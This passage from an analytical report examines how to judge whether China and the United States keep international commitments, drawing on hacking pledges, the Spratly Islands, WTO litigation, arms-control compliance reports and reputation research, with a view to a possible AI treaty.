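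Advocates can list the understanding as a promise kept if they use only the record up to June 2016, or as a promise broken if they look only at 2018. The fairest summary is probably that visible hacking of American companies fell steeply, for reasons that may have had little to do with the pledge, and that credible charges of state-backed commercial theft followed but have not been tried in court.

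### Xi's remark about the Spratly Islands

The Spratlys are reefs and islets in the South China Sea that China and several of its neighbours claim. At the same news conference, Xi said that China's construction there did not "target or impact any country" and that "China does not intend to pursue militarization." Both quotations are the interpreter's English, as given in the transcript.

By then China had turned seven reefs into artificial islands, which eventually covered about 3,200 acres. It built a long runway and hangars for 24 fighter aircraft on each of the three largest, Fiery Cross, Subi and Mischief. In December 2016 the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a CSIS project, published satellite images showing anti-aircraft guns and other defensive weapons on all seven islands. In May 2018 CNBC reported, citing US intelligence, that China had put anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles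 on those three.

Unlike the hacking case, where the promise is fairly clear but the facts are uncertain, this case has clear facts, and people disagree about the promise. American officials have treated the remark as a pledge. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2019 that Xi had promised Obama not to militarise the islands, and in 2020 the State Department listed the remark among China's "empty promises".

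The transcript partly supports the view that there was no agreement to break. Obama said "we've agreed" about hacking, but on the South China Sea he said only that he had "conveyed" his concerns about construction and militarisation. Xi stated an intention, without defining militarisation or saying how long the intention would last. Five months earlier, in April 2015, China's Foreign Ministry had said publicly that the islands would serve military defence as well as civilian needs. Beijing later called the weapons defensive and accused the United States of militarising the area with its naval patrols, one of which passed close to Subi Reef a month after Xi's remark. Stapleton Roy, a former US ambassador to China, thought that Xi had been offering a compromise and that Washington missed the chance to accept it.

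The critics' best reply is that a president who publicly answers another president's worry expects people to rely on what he says. Runways and hangars for fighter aircraft also take a long time to plan, so Xi may well have known about them when he spoke, though no published evidence shows that he did. It is also hard to see what "militarisation" was supposed to mean if it did not include anti-ship missiles. The remark was misleading at best, which is a good reason to discount what Xi says about his intentions, but it is weaker evidence of how China would treat a signed agreement with defined limits.

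### Fixing the list before looking at the outcomes

Analysts can avoid choosing convenient examples by deciding which commitments to examine before finding out whether the state kept them. To study how governments write treaties, Barbara Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* (2016) used a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations Treaty Series, in which governments register their treaties. About half had formal provisions for settling disputes, a figure nobody could have got from studying only famous treaties. The same sampling method would also work for studying whether governments comply with their treaties.

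For China, a researcher could start with the agreements in the UN series to which China is a party. That would leave out political commitments such as the hacking understanding, which need a separate list. Governments publish useful lists of these after summits. *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, appeared the day after the news conference, before anyone could know how its items would turn out. A researcher would learn more by following up every item on such lists than by looking up only the famous ones.

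The researcher would also need a rule for what counts as a commitment and would have to apply it to every advocate's preferred examples. If Xi's remark about the Spratlys counts because a leader stated an intention in public, the stated intentions that MIRI collects must count too. If the rule instead requires both sides to have accepted the same terms, it excludes most remarks like Xi's and most of MIRI's examples.

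A simple random sample would contain mostly easy agreements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has made 1,000 commitments and 40 of them are deep. A random sample of 100 would include about four deep ones, too few to estimate how often China breaks them. It would be better to examine all 40 and a random 60 of the other 960. If China broke ten of the deep commitments and three of the sampled easy ones, the breach rates would be 25% and 5%. The rate for all 1,000 would be about 5.8%, because nearly all of them are easy, whereas pooling the 100 would give a misleading 13%. Someone deciding whether to sign a demanding AI treaty should care mainly about the 25% rate for deep commitments. Sorting real commitments by depth would bring back the problem of the unobservable baseline, so researchers should do this sorting, too, before they look at outcomes.

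For each commitment, they would then write down what would count as a breach and when they would check for one. Under a five-year rule, they would judge the hacking understanding in September 2020, when both the early decline and the later charges were known. Two teams with opposite expectations could agree on these rules in advance and score the cases separately, so readers could see where the teams differ.

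Many commitments would have to be scored "unknown", and the researchers should report the number. If 7 of 100 commitments were broken, 63 were kept and 30 are unknown, the breach rate could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. The range would probably be widest for secret military and cyber programmes.

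## Comparing the records of rival states

Even if researchers scored every commitment by the same rule, they would detect violations more easily in some states than in others. Suppose two states each have 50 obligations. State A violates 10% of them, and observers detect 80% of its violations, or four out of five. State B violates 30%, but observers detect only 20% of its violations, or three out of 15. Anyone who counts only known violations will rate B as more reliable than A, although B committed three times as many.

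With v again the violation rate and d the detection probability, the worse state B looks better whenever

d for B ÷ d for A < v for A ÷ v for B

Here the right-hand side is one third, and observers catch B's violations only a quarter as often as A's, so the count of known violations ranks the two states in the wrong order. If observers caught 40% of B's violations, the public would know of six by B and four by A, and the ranking would be correct.

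More of a government's treaty breaches are likely to come out if the country has a free press, independent courts and an opposition that wants to embarrass the government. In a comparison of the United States and China, this probably makes China's record look better than it should wherever the evidence has to come from inside the country. It matters less where the evidence comes from satellites, air samples or trade statistics.

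### Unequal obligations

In June 2020 Christopher Ford, then a senior arms control official at the US State Department, conceded at a Council on Foreign Relations virtual roundtable that China appeared much less often than Russia in American reports on treaty compliance. He said this was because China generally refused to negotiate in good faith, which left "just less to assess compliance with".

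A state can violate only the treaties it has joined, whatever its reasons for staying out of others. Russia could violate the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe because it had joined them, while China belonged to none of the three. Similarly, China ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996 and lost a major case under it 20 years later. The United States never joined the convention, so no state can bring such a case against it.

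In trade, China often has the heavier obligations. CSIS's *How Influential is China in the World Trade Organization?* reports that China promised deeper reforms when it joined than any other member that entered after the WTO was founded, except Russia. For example, most members may tax their exports freely, but China gave up most of that right, which was one reason it lost a case over rare earth minerals. An American export tax on the same minerals would not have broken WTO rules, though the US constitution forbids export taxes.

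If one state's obligations are harder to keep than another's, comparing their overall breach rates can make the more reliable state look worse, even when observers detect every breach. Suppose state C has 40 deep obligations and ten shallow ones, and breaks eight of the deep ones and none of the shallow. State D has ten deep obligations and 40 shallow ones, and breaks three deep and two shallow. Overall, C breaks 16% of its obligations and D breaks 10%. But C breaks 20% of its deep obligations against D's 30%, and none of its shallow ones against D's 5%. C complies more often in both categories, but its overall breach rate is higher because it took on more deep obligations, which are harder to keep. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. Applying each state's breach rates to the same mix of obligations corrects for it. With half deep and half shallow obligations, C's breach rate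 would be 10% and D's 17.5%.

This correction works only if both states have made commitments of each kind. China has made almost no commitments to limit its nuclear arms, so there is little to compare with the American record.

### Leaving and cheating

The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, the INF Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. It left the Paris climate agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. All of these agreements except the Iran deal had a clause allowing a party to leave after giving notice, so withdrawing from them was not a violation.

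The Iran deal is harder to classify because it had no such clause and Washington regarded it as a political commitment rather than a binding treaty. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, a 2020 commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks nuclear weapons, says the Trump administration withdrew from the deal and then violated it.

A state's reasons for leaving a treaty matter more for judging its reliability than whether it gave the required notice. Washington left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile, a charge the Federation also thinks is probably true. Leaving after a partner cheats is poor evidence of how a state treats a partner that complies. Before Washington left the Iran nuclear deal, UN inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was observing the deal's nuclear limits. *Fact, Fiction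 in China's Critique of U.S. Arms Control*, from the US government's international broadcaster VOA, says that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo justified leaving by citing Iran's ballistic missiles and its conduct in the Middle East, neither of which those limits covered. Of all the American exits, this one probably gives a future partner the most reason to worry.

A partner may care as much about exits as about breaches. Let b be the chance in any year that a state secretly breaks an agreement and w the chance that it withdraws. The chance that the agreement is still intact after n years is

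(1 − b − w)^n

Suppose one state has a 1% chance of breaching an agreement each year and a 5% chance of withdrawing from it, while another has a 4% chance of breaching and never withdraws. The first state's agreement has a 54% chance of surviving ten years, and the second's has a 66% chance. A partner who wants the agreement to last should prefer the second state, although it is four times as likely to breach in any given year.

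A withdrawal at least comes with a warning, while the victim of a secret breach may go on honouring the agreement for years. Each year, the first state poses a 1% risk of breach and a 5% risk of withdrawal, while the second poses a 4% risk of breach. The first is therefore the better partner only if a breach does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a withdrawal. The harm from a withdrawal depends on what the partner has already given up. Iran, for example, had removed centrifuges and shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad before the United States left the nuclear deal.

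China has made few comparable exits, but a government can also disown a treaty without leaving it, and a count of withdrawals would miss this. In 2017 a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that the Sino-British Joint Declaration, the 1984 treaty on Hong Kong, was a historical document that no longer had any practical significance. In the treaty, China promised that Hong Kong would keep its own way of life until 2047. In 2021 Britain declared that China was in continuing breach of the treaty, which China denies.

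### When a government scores its rivals

Many lists of Chinese and Russian violations draw on a report that the US president must send to Congress every year. The latest public edition appears to be the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers conduct in 2024. State Department lawyers and policy officials compare the wording of each obligation with evidence from intelligence agencies, inspections, diplomacy and public sources. The director of national intelligence must agree to the text, and the Defense and Energy departments and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are consulted on it. Some findings appear only in secret annexes.

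Counting the US State Department's "compliance concerns" as "violations" overstates what the US government has concluded. The department uses "violation" when the United States has decided that a state broke a binding treaty, and "compliance concern" when it has reason to suspect a breach but has not reached a decision because the facts or the law are unclear. For political promises, the department uses "adherence" instead of "compliance".

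In its main entry on China in the 2025 edition, the department raises concerns about compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, whereas it finds Russia and North Korea in violation. It assesses that China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, which would have overlapped with China's membership of the convention from 1984. The department says it lacks the information to tell whether China destroyed what was left, and notes that China's annual declarations have never mentioned the programme or its two suspected production sites. It also objects to research on marine toxins at Chinese military institutions. On nuclear testing, it only repeats earlier concerns about China's lack of openness.

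The United States judges itself fully compliant with all its treaty obligations. The State Department writes that when another country raises a "legitimate compliance concern", the United States reviews the matter "to confirm" that it complied. Some of its legal distinctions also favour it. When Russia suspended its obligations under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in 2007, the United States called this a violation because the treaty allowed no such suspension. In December 2023 the United States suspended its own obligations and called that lawful, because Russia had since left the treaty and invaded Ukraine, another member. The legal argument is serious, and Russia's conduct was plainly worse, but an outside scorer would want to hear the other side before accepting the argument.

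Critics have faulted the series both for making claims with too little evidence and for being too vague. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the 2020 edition spent seven pages on Iran's nuclear activities without mentioning the nuclear deal, and gave almost no public evidence for its claims about nuclear testing. The edition stated in one sentence that Russia had run experiments with a nuclear yield, and in the next that Washington did not know how many, "if any", of certain kinds it had run in 2019. Both statements can be true, since the first covers a longer period, but readers cannot check either. The Federation feared that the administration was using the findings to justify abandoning treaties. Spring and Dodge (2012), in the Heritage Foundation paper *Annual Compliance Report*, called the 2012 edition "an exercise in ambiguity" and asked for firmer analysis.

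Fu Cong, then head of arms control at China's Foreign Ministry, posted a list of "glaring omissions" from the 2020 edition. The list included the US withdrawals from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties and the Iran deal, the withdrawal of the American signature from the Arms Trade Treaty, and talk of new nuclear tests. Most of these were not breaches, so a document about breaches did not need to cover them, though it did discuss the INF withdrawal. They are relevant to the separate question of whether the United States is a dependable partner.

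Fu wrote that the United States was the only possessor of chemical weapons that had not finished destroying its stockpile. This was true among the countries that had declared stockpiles of their own under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though VOA called it false, pointing to countries suspected of hiding stocks and to Japanese munitions still buried in China. The final deadline was in 2012. Russia missed it by five years, and the United States, which cited environmental concerns for its delay, finished in July 2023. Inspectors watched the American work throughout and nobody suspected Washington of wanting to keep the weapons, so the delay is little evidence of bad faith. But the United States still missed a treaty obligation, and a similar lapse by China would feature prominently on a list of its failings.

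The best defence of the American reports is their history, which includes corrections that pure propaganda would not contain. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) reviews the series from its first edition in 1984. Some charges proved correct. The Soviet foreign minister eventually admitted that the Krasnoyarsk radar was "a clear violation" of the ABM Treaty, and the Soviet Union began to dismantle it. The reports became milder when Moscow's behaviour improved in the late 1980s, and for years they found Russia in compliance with its main strategic arms treaties while condemning its conduct under other agreements. They also dropped a mistaken charge. American officials had suspected the Soviet Union of testing nuclear weapons above an agreed limit, but joint experiments that began in the late 1980s showed that it had not.

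The same history shows how uneven the reports are. Ford quotes a passage from the 1984 edition that presents the very doubtful "yellow rain" charge as confidently as the sound one about the Soviet biological weapons programme. The early editions covered only the Soviet Union, and a 1994 law extended the reports to other countries. The public text omitted nuclear testing for years and then included it again. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, found that the biological weapons section profiled only Russia in 2018 but several countries in 2019. A chart of China's entries by year would therefore partly reflect what Washington chose to cover.

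Comparing the records would also show what officials were allowed to publish. Ford (2026), in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, recalls that the few public sentences on Chinese testing in the 2020 edition of the US compliance report were "all we had permission to say", with more in a classified annex. He finds the recent American charge highly credible, partly for this reason. Readers without access to the annex can treat his judgment as a former insider's opinion but not as a second source, because it rests on the same government's intelligence.

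The US trade office has reported to Congress on China's WTO compliance since 2002, and China's Ministry of Commerce began publishing reports on American compliance in 2023. Each government has more reason to look for the other's breaches than for its own. The reports are therefore useful mainly for finding possible violations, which the reader then has to check against other sources.

### Who breaks trade rules most

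The WTO offers a better comparison, because panels of outside experts judge all members and publish their findings. *Litigating Rivalry* (Comerma 2026) counts every complaint against four large powers from 1995 to September 2025. The United States faced 165, the European Union (EU) 98, China 53 and Russia 11. Since complainants usually win, the United States looks like the worst offender.

However, big traders give other members more to complain about, and China joined the WTO seven years after it began. CSIS's *The WTO in Wonderland* (2016), by the China specialist Scott Kennedy, therefore compared each member's share of complaints with its share of world trade. The United States accounted for 11.7% of trade but faced 24.9% of complaints, while China accounted for 8.1% of trade and faced 7.2% of complaints. The EU did best, facing 82 complaints when 176 would be expected from its 34% share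 of trade.

The EU's 34% share of trade must include trade between EU countries, such as German cars sold in France, which hardly ever leads to a WTO case. If about three fifths of the EU's trade was internal, as is usual, leaving it out moves the EU from best to second best.

| Respondent | Complaints, 1995 to September 2025 | Complaints per year of membership | Share of complaints ÷ share of trade, to 2016 | The same without trade inside the EU |
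|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 165 | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| EU | 98 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| China | 53 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The comparison also depends on the period. Other members gave China a grace period and brought only two cases against it in its first five years as a member. From 2006 to 2010, China faced almost 24% of all complaints while accounting for 8.2% of world trade, a ratio of 2.9. From 2011 to 2016, the ratio was about 1.8. Kennedy concluded that China's recent record was on a par with that of the United States, and that neither was flattering.

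None of these figures counts violations. Comerma explains that governments sue when they expect to gain more than they lose, which makes litigation a form of "selective enforcement". About 70% of the complaints against China came from the United States and the EU, while a much wider range of countries sued those two. Kennedy thinks smaller members hold back because they fear retaliation and because China's opaque policymaking makes evidence hard to collect. China would then resemble state B in the example above. Comerma adds that rivalry may lead the United States and the EU to sue China more than they otherwise would. That would increase the number of complaints against China, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

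The ranking changes again when we compare what members do after they lose. By Kennedy's count, panels had ruled entirely for the complainants in 16 of 18 completed cases against China, and China technically complied every time. The United States took more than a decade to remove cotton subsidies that Brazil had challenged in 2002, and in 2016 it still had not opened its online gambling market after losing to Antigua and Barbuda. World Trade Scanner's *Leading Solar and Electronics Producer China Asks for WTO Panel against India* (2026) lists the United States, the EU and Indonesia as the members still reporting on unfinished compliance this year. One of the American cases concerns a copyright rule that a panel faulted in 2000. Simon Lester of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours free trade, wrote that China does "a reasonably good job" of complying with rulings, and that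 its record looks even better when compared with those of the United States and the EU (quoted in Econlib, 2019).

This is the strongest evidence in China's favour from any international court, but a WTO ruling only requires a member to change its policy from then on, with no compensation for the past. *China's Response to WTO Complaints Filed Against It* (Lester and Zhu, 2018) describes a 25% charge that China put on some imported car parts when the tariff for parts was 10%. The WTO adopted the ruling against China in January 2009, and China promptly repealed the charge, by the end of August. By then the charge had protected Chinese parts makers for several years. A state gives up little by complying after it loses if the policy has already achieved its aim. CSIS gives wind power subsidies and limits on rare earth exports as cases where the change came too late to matter much.

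Formal compliance can also fall short of real change. In 2012 a panel found that China was illegally protecting UnionPay, its card payment company. China rewrote its rules, but American Express began processing domestic payments there only in 2020 and a Mastercard venture only in 2024. A scorer who looked only at the rules would record compliance and miss the years of delay in the market.

Since 2019, losing parties have also been able to avoid implementing a ruling by appealing it. The United States blocked the appointment of appeal judges, and MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026) confirms that the Appellate Body still can't hear appeals. An appeal therefore keeps the ruling from taking effect, and the losing member can't be recorded as failing to implement it. China appealed in this way in 2023, after a panel ruled against its retaliation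 for American steel tariffs. The United States has done so several times, most recently over the clean energy tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act, according to LexisNexis' *WTO establishes panel on India automotive incentives and receives US tax appeal* (2026). China and the EU have joined a substitute appeals system, which now has 58 members according to the European Parliament's *The European Union and the World Trade Organization*, but the United States has not. Recent implementation records therefore reveal less about all three than older records do.

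### Great powers that lose in court

Critics of China often cite its response to the South China Sea ruling. In 2013 the Philippines brought a case under the Law of the Sea convention, and China refused to take part. In July 2016 the arbitrators ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea, and China declared the ruling null and void. Later that year China let Filipino fishermen return to Scarborough Shoal, as part of the ruling implied it should, but it still did not accept the ruling. Since then, Chinese coast guard ships have fired water cannon at Philippine vessels, and in 2025 China declared a nature reserve at the shoal.

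To judge whether this sets China apart, we need to know how other great powers behave when they lose a case. Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1984 for arming the contra rebels and mining its harbours. Washington argued that the court had no jurisdiction, lost on that point and stopped taking part in the case. The court ruled against it in June 1986 and ordered it to pay reparations. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance, and Congress approved $100 million for the contras the same year. The United States never paid the reparations, and Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991, after a government friendlier to Washington took office.

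Russia's case was smaller. In 2013 it seized the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship flying the Dutch flag, with 30 people aboard. When the Netherlands sued, Russia refused to take part. An international tribunal ordered Russia to release the ship and crew on payment of a bond. Russia ignored the order but freed the crew weeks later under its own amnesty. Arbitrators later awarded the Netherlands about €5.4 million. In 2019 the two governments settled for €2.7 million, and Russia did not admit that the ruling bound it.

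The three governments' legal positions were more alike than any of them would admit. Each denied that the judges had authority over the dispute, but each had accepted a treaty under which the judges decide that question themselves. Shortly before the 2016 ruling, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote that no permanent member of the Security Council had ever accepted an international court's ruling that it thought infringed its sovereignty or security. Britain may be an exception. It lost two international rulings over the Chagos Islands and, after years of resistance, signed a treaty in 2025 to hand them to Mauritius.

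If almost any great power would have rejected the South China Sea ruling, the rejection does little to distinguish China from the United States. It is still evidence that Beijing will defy a tribunal over territory it cares about. What happened afterward also differed. American support for the contras ended and Russia paid some money, but China still occupies Mischief Reef, which the arbitrators placed in waters where the Philippines has the rights to resources. Three famous cases are also a poor sample, because governments settle or avoid many disputes long before a judgment.

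### Whether courts make American promises firmer

Dodge and Hochberg's argument that American courts would hold American companies to an AI treaty has some support in law. The US constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme law of the land", and American judges rule against their own government far more freely than Chinese judges do.

*Medellín v. Texas* shows that a president may be unable to make the United States comply with a treaty. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had never told him that he could contact his consulate, a right guaranteed by the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to reconsider the cases of Medellín and 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but a few days later he also withdrew the United States from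 the protocol that had given the court jurisdiction. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the ruling did not bind American courts. The treaties behind it were not "self-executing", so judges could not enforce the obligation until Congress passed a law, and the president could not make it enforceable alone. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach of international law.

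American courts could enforce an AI treaty against American companies only if its text took effect directly as domestic law or Congress passed a law to carry it out. Congress passed such a law for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and commercial plants now have to file declarations and admit inspectors. The same law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad, neither of which the convention provides for. Congress can also override a treaty with a later statute. Courts can do little about a secret government programme if nobody brings a case.

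Independent institutions can even slow compliance. *Supplying Compliance*, Brewster and Chilton's study of how the United States responds to WTO rulings, found that compliance depends heavily on which branch of government has to act. The executive branch usually changes its own regulations, but rulings that need a vote in Congress often wait for years. A one-party government faces fewer such obstacles both to complying and to refusing to comply.

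Research is mixed on whether democracies keep their promises better than autocracies. Kurt Gaubatz found in 1996 that alliances between democracies last longer than others. In 2009 Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel found that autocracies become more likely to break their alliances when a new leader with different supporters takes power, while democracies do not. But Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that democracies are less likely to come to an ally's aid in war, because voters and leaders change their minds. Simmons's IMF study found that governments with a strong rule of law complied more, but democracy itself did not improve compliance.

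Alliances and currency rules are very different from AI, and democracies also choose which agreements to join, so none of this evidence settles how either country would treat an AI treaty. The findings on the rule of law give Dodge and Hochberg's claim moderate support for published rules that apply to private firms, but very little for military or intelligence programmes, over which neither country's courts have much power.

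### Several records for one country

The rankings in this comparison change with the subject. China's record looks good for implementing trade rulings, poor for the South China Sea and nearly empty for nuclear arms limits. Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard specialist on Chinese foreign policy, argues in *China in a World of Orders* (2019) that we should expect this variation. He separates the orders that govern fields such as military affairs, human rights, trade, the environment and information, and finds that China supports some, opposes others and partly supports the rest. He rejects the idea of a single American-led order that China either accepts or challenges.

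Mazarr, Heath and Cevallos (2018), in *China and the International Order*, a RAND study for the Pentagon, reached a similar view by a different method. They judged that China's participation in the international order since the 1980s rivaled that of most other countries, leaving aside liberal values and human rights. In trade and the control of weapons exports, China backed the main norms but fell "far short of complete compliance", and its industrial policy seemed designed to evade the spirit of the rules. They also found that China, like the United States, demands exceptions when it sees vital interests at stake.

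That last finding suggests an objection to Johnston's division. If compliance depends on how much a rule threatens a vital interest, sorting by field may hide the real pattern. China might respond similarly to a trade rule and a maritime rule that both threaten something its leadership cares about, and comply easily with the other rules in both fields. Supporting an order also differs from being reliable within it, since a government will support rules that suit it.

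Others think the variation in China's conduct is only superficial. In *The Long Game* (2021), Rush Doshi, who later worked on China policy in the Biden White House, draws on Communist Party documents to argue that Beijing has followed one long strategy to displace American power, cooperating or obstructing as needed. If Doshi is right, China's good conduct in a field could end once it had served its purpose. But the two accounts are compatible for the years they describe, since a single strategy can produce different conduct in different fields. They differ mainly on how long the good conduct will last, which can't be determined from a tally of past compliance.

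Even a single field, such as trade, can include dissimilar cases. China repealed its charge on car parts within months of a ruling but took years to let foreign payment card companies into its market. Narrower categories would group more similar cases together, but each would contain fewer cases from which to predict anything.

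## Whether conduct in one field predicts conduct in another

Even a complete and fair record of a state's conduct describes only old agreements, and a forecaster wants to know how the state will treat a new one. Scholars have argued for decades over whether past conduct predicts future conduct, treating it as a question about reputation, meaning what others expect of a state because of how it has behaved. Most of their evidence is about whether governments judge each other by past conduct. Far fewer studies check whether those judgments are correct.

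### One reputation or several

In *How International Law Works* (2008), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman argues that each state has a reputation for complying with international law, which other states use to predict whether it will keep its next agreement. According to Brewster's *The limits of reputation on compliance* (2009), Guzman holds that a breach damages a state's reputation most in the field where it occurs and less in others. On this view, the breach affects other fields because a government that breaks a promise probably cares less about the future than people thought, which makes all its promises less reliable.

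The economists Kehoe and Cole argue in *Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt* (1997) that wanting to borrow again may not be enough to make a country repay its debts, but that it may repay if it has many other relationships that depend on trust. In 2009 Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel found that pairs of countries with more environmental treaties in common also held more of each other's assets. We would expect this if joining costly treaties shows that a government is patient, though friendly countries might sign more treaties together and hold more of each other's assets anyway.

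Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, had already argued that a state has several reputations. In their model, the cost of complying with an agreement rises and falls, and a state complies as long as the agreement is worth more to it than the current cost. Suppose one trade agreement is worth 3 to a state and another is worth 10, and a recession raises the cost of complying with either to 5. The state will break the first and keep the second. So a breach should worry another partner only if the same kinds of shock affect its agreement and the state values that agreement no more than the one it broke.

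A state's reputation can also vary by partner. When a small group of Haitians turned back American troops at Port-au-Prince, a US policymaker said American credibility had suffered. Downs and Jones think German officials had no reason to doubt that the United States would defend Germany, because Washington obviously valued that commitment far more than the one in Haiti. The episode was more informative for a small ally that mattered to Washington about as much as Haiti did.

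Downs and Jones support their theory with examples, not a systematic test. The United States paid its NATO bills while it was behind on its United Nations dues, and NATO members fought Yugoslavia together during a trade dispute over bananas. Governments do sometimes punish a breach in one field by acting in another, but Downs and Jones regard this as coercion rather than a loss of trust. A government that had lost trust in a partner would cut cooperation in the fields where it was most vulnerable to another breach, whereas sanctions target the fields where the violator has most to lose. Washington threatened to keep China out of the WTO over human rights, but did not oppose China's participation in arms or environmental agreements.

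A survey experiment, *Reputation and Compliance with International Human Rights Law* (2019), found a pattern closer to Guzman's ripples. It asked 1,098 Americans to imagine that South Korea had promised in a security treaty not to mistreat prisoners of war. Some read that it had kept the promise, and others that it had tortured captured North Korean agents. Those told of the breach rated South Korea 23.3 percentage points less likely to keep a new treaty protecting historical artifacts in wartime. Their confidence was 4.7 points higher for the artifacts treaty than for a new treaty on prisoners, and another 10 points higher for a tariff treaty.

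Nobody rated the tariff treaty after reading that South Korea had complied, so the experiment can't show how much the breach hurt South Korea's reputation on trade. Americans may just expect an ally to keep its tariff promises, though many did treat the issues as separate in their written explanations. When 1,000 South Koreans predicted what Americans would think, they expected as much distrust over tariffs as over artifacts. People may therefore overestimate how far a breach will damage their own country's reputation.

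Most of this disagreement comes down to one quantity. Let t be the chance that whatever drove a state's conduct in the old field will also drive it in the new one. Then

chance it is reliable in the new field = t × chance it is reliable in the old field + (1 − t) × what we would have thought without the record

If a reader starts at even odds that a state is reliable, a proven violation that counts 8 to 1 against it lowers the chance that it is reliable in the old field to 11%. The effect on a new field depends on t, the share of that drop that carries over. The chance for the new field falls to 19% if t is 0.8, but only to 42% if t is 0.2. Guzman thinks t shrinks as the fields grow further apart but stays above zero. Downs and Jones think t is often close to zero and depends more on costs and values than on subject.

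Brewster adds that a breach in one field can even be a sign of better compliance in another. For example, a Green government that breaks a trade agreement because the agreement restricts environmental rules is probably more likely than its predecessor to keep environmental treaties.

### Whose reputation it is

Guzman assigns reputation to the state, which outlasts the governments that decide whether to comply. Brewster points out that a government with two years left in office has little reason to protect a reputation that its successors will use. A dictator may take a longer view when secure, but may not when facing a revolt.

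Observers also have to decide what to blame for a breach. Brewster's example is the Bush administration's treatment of prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. If other governments blamed that administration's policies, the next election could repair much of the damage to the United States' reputation. If they blamed what American voters would tolerate, repair would take several elections. If they blamed the freedom the constitution gives a president in wartime, only a constitutional change or a long run of better conduct would help.

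*Reputation and Sovereign Default* (Amador and Phelan, 2021) models a government borrower that switches back and forth between a committed type that cannot default and an opportunistic type that can. The opportunistic type borrows exactly as the committed type would, so lenders can identify it only when it defaults. A government's record therefore becomes less informative as it ages. If a government has a 5% chance each year of switching from reliable to unreliable or back, a reader who was 90% sure of its reliability when it last faced a test should be only 64% sure ten years later and 53% sure after 25 years.

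### Do governments look at the past at all?

The political scientist Jonathan Mercer doubts that states acquire reputations easily. *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) examines how officials judged one another during crises over Morocco and Bosnia before the First World War. Mercer argues that people attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they welcome to circumstances. So when an adversary backs down, officials attribute the retreat to pressure and expect the adversary to stand firm next time. They also forgive allies more readily than adversaries.

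If officials read treaty records in the same way, Americans will attribute China's breaches to its character and its compliance to its circumstances, and Chinese officials will do the reverse. Giving breaches more weight is partly sound, because a proven breach is usually stronger evidence than a kept promise. It becomes a bias when people do it only when judging their rivals.

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press argues that leaders judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests, not its past conduct. Between 1958 and 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly threatened Western access to Berlin and let the deadlines pass. Press found that American and British officials took his threats more seriously over time despite this record, because Soviet nuclear forces were growing.

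Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that treating past conduct and interests as rival explanations is misleading, because governments infer a state's interests partly from what it has done. They also noticed that Mercer and Press had a selection problem because they studied crises. A state with a strong reputation for standing firm will face fewer crises, and a study of crises leaves out the ones that never began. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo looked at when disputes start and found that a state's earlier conduct was closely linked to whether others challenged it later, even in different circumstances.

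These studies concern resolve, meaning willingness to fight, rather than willingness to keep a treaty. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review of newer books, finds progress towards a consensus that reputation matters but criticizes scholars' continued focus on resolve. Douglas Gibler's *The Costs of Reneging* (2008) is closer to the question of compliance. It finds that individual leaders' records of keeping alliances affect whether they can form new ones. Kaplow's *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* finds that, among states that sought nuclear weapons, those that had joined more nonproliferation agreements were less likely to face sanctions or attacks on their nuclear facilities. Governments evidently consider a state's history, at least within one field.

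Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that even a leader's choices at home can shape what foreigners expect in a crisis, as long as the issue is prominent and the costs are similar. This fits Downs and Jones's argument, since similar costs can arise in very different fields.

### What lenders learn from a default

Lenders have faced a similar forecasting problem for centuries, with their own money at stake. *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), by the political scientist Michael Tomz, uses the history of government borrowing to explain how they judge borrowers. Tomz distinguishes three types: stalwarts, which repay in good times and bad; fair-weather borrowers, which usually repay only in good times; and lemons, which often default even then. Lenders cannot observe a borrower's type directly, so they infer it from whether the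 borrower pays and roughly how hard it is to pay. They start with a belief about the borrower's type and revise it when the borrower doesn't act as they would expect that type to act in the circumstances.

Bayes' rule gives much the same result. In the table, which uses invented numbers, investors begin 80% sure that a country is a fair-weather borrower.

| | Stalwart | Fair-weather | Lemon |
|---|---|---|---|
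| Chance of paying in good times | 98% | 95% | 40% |
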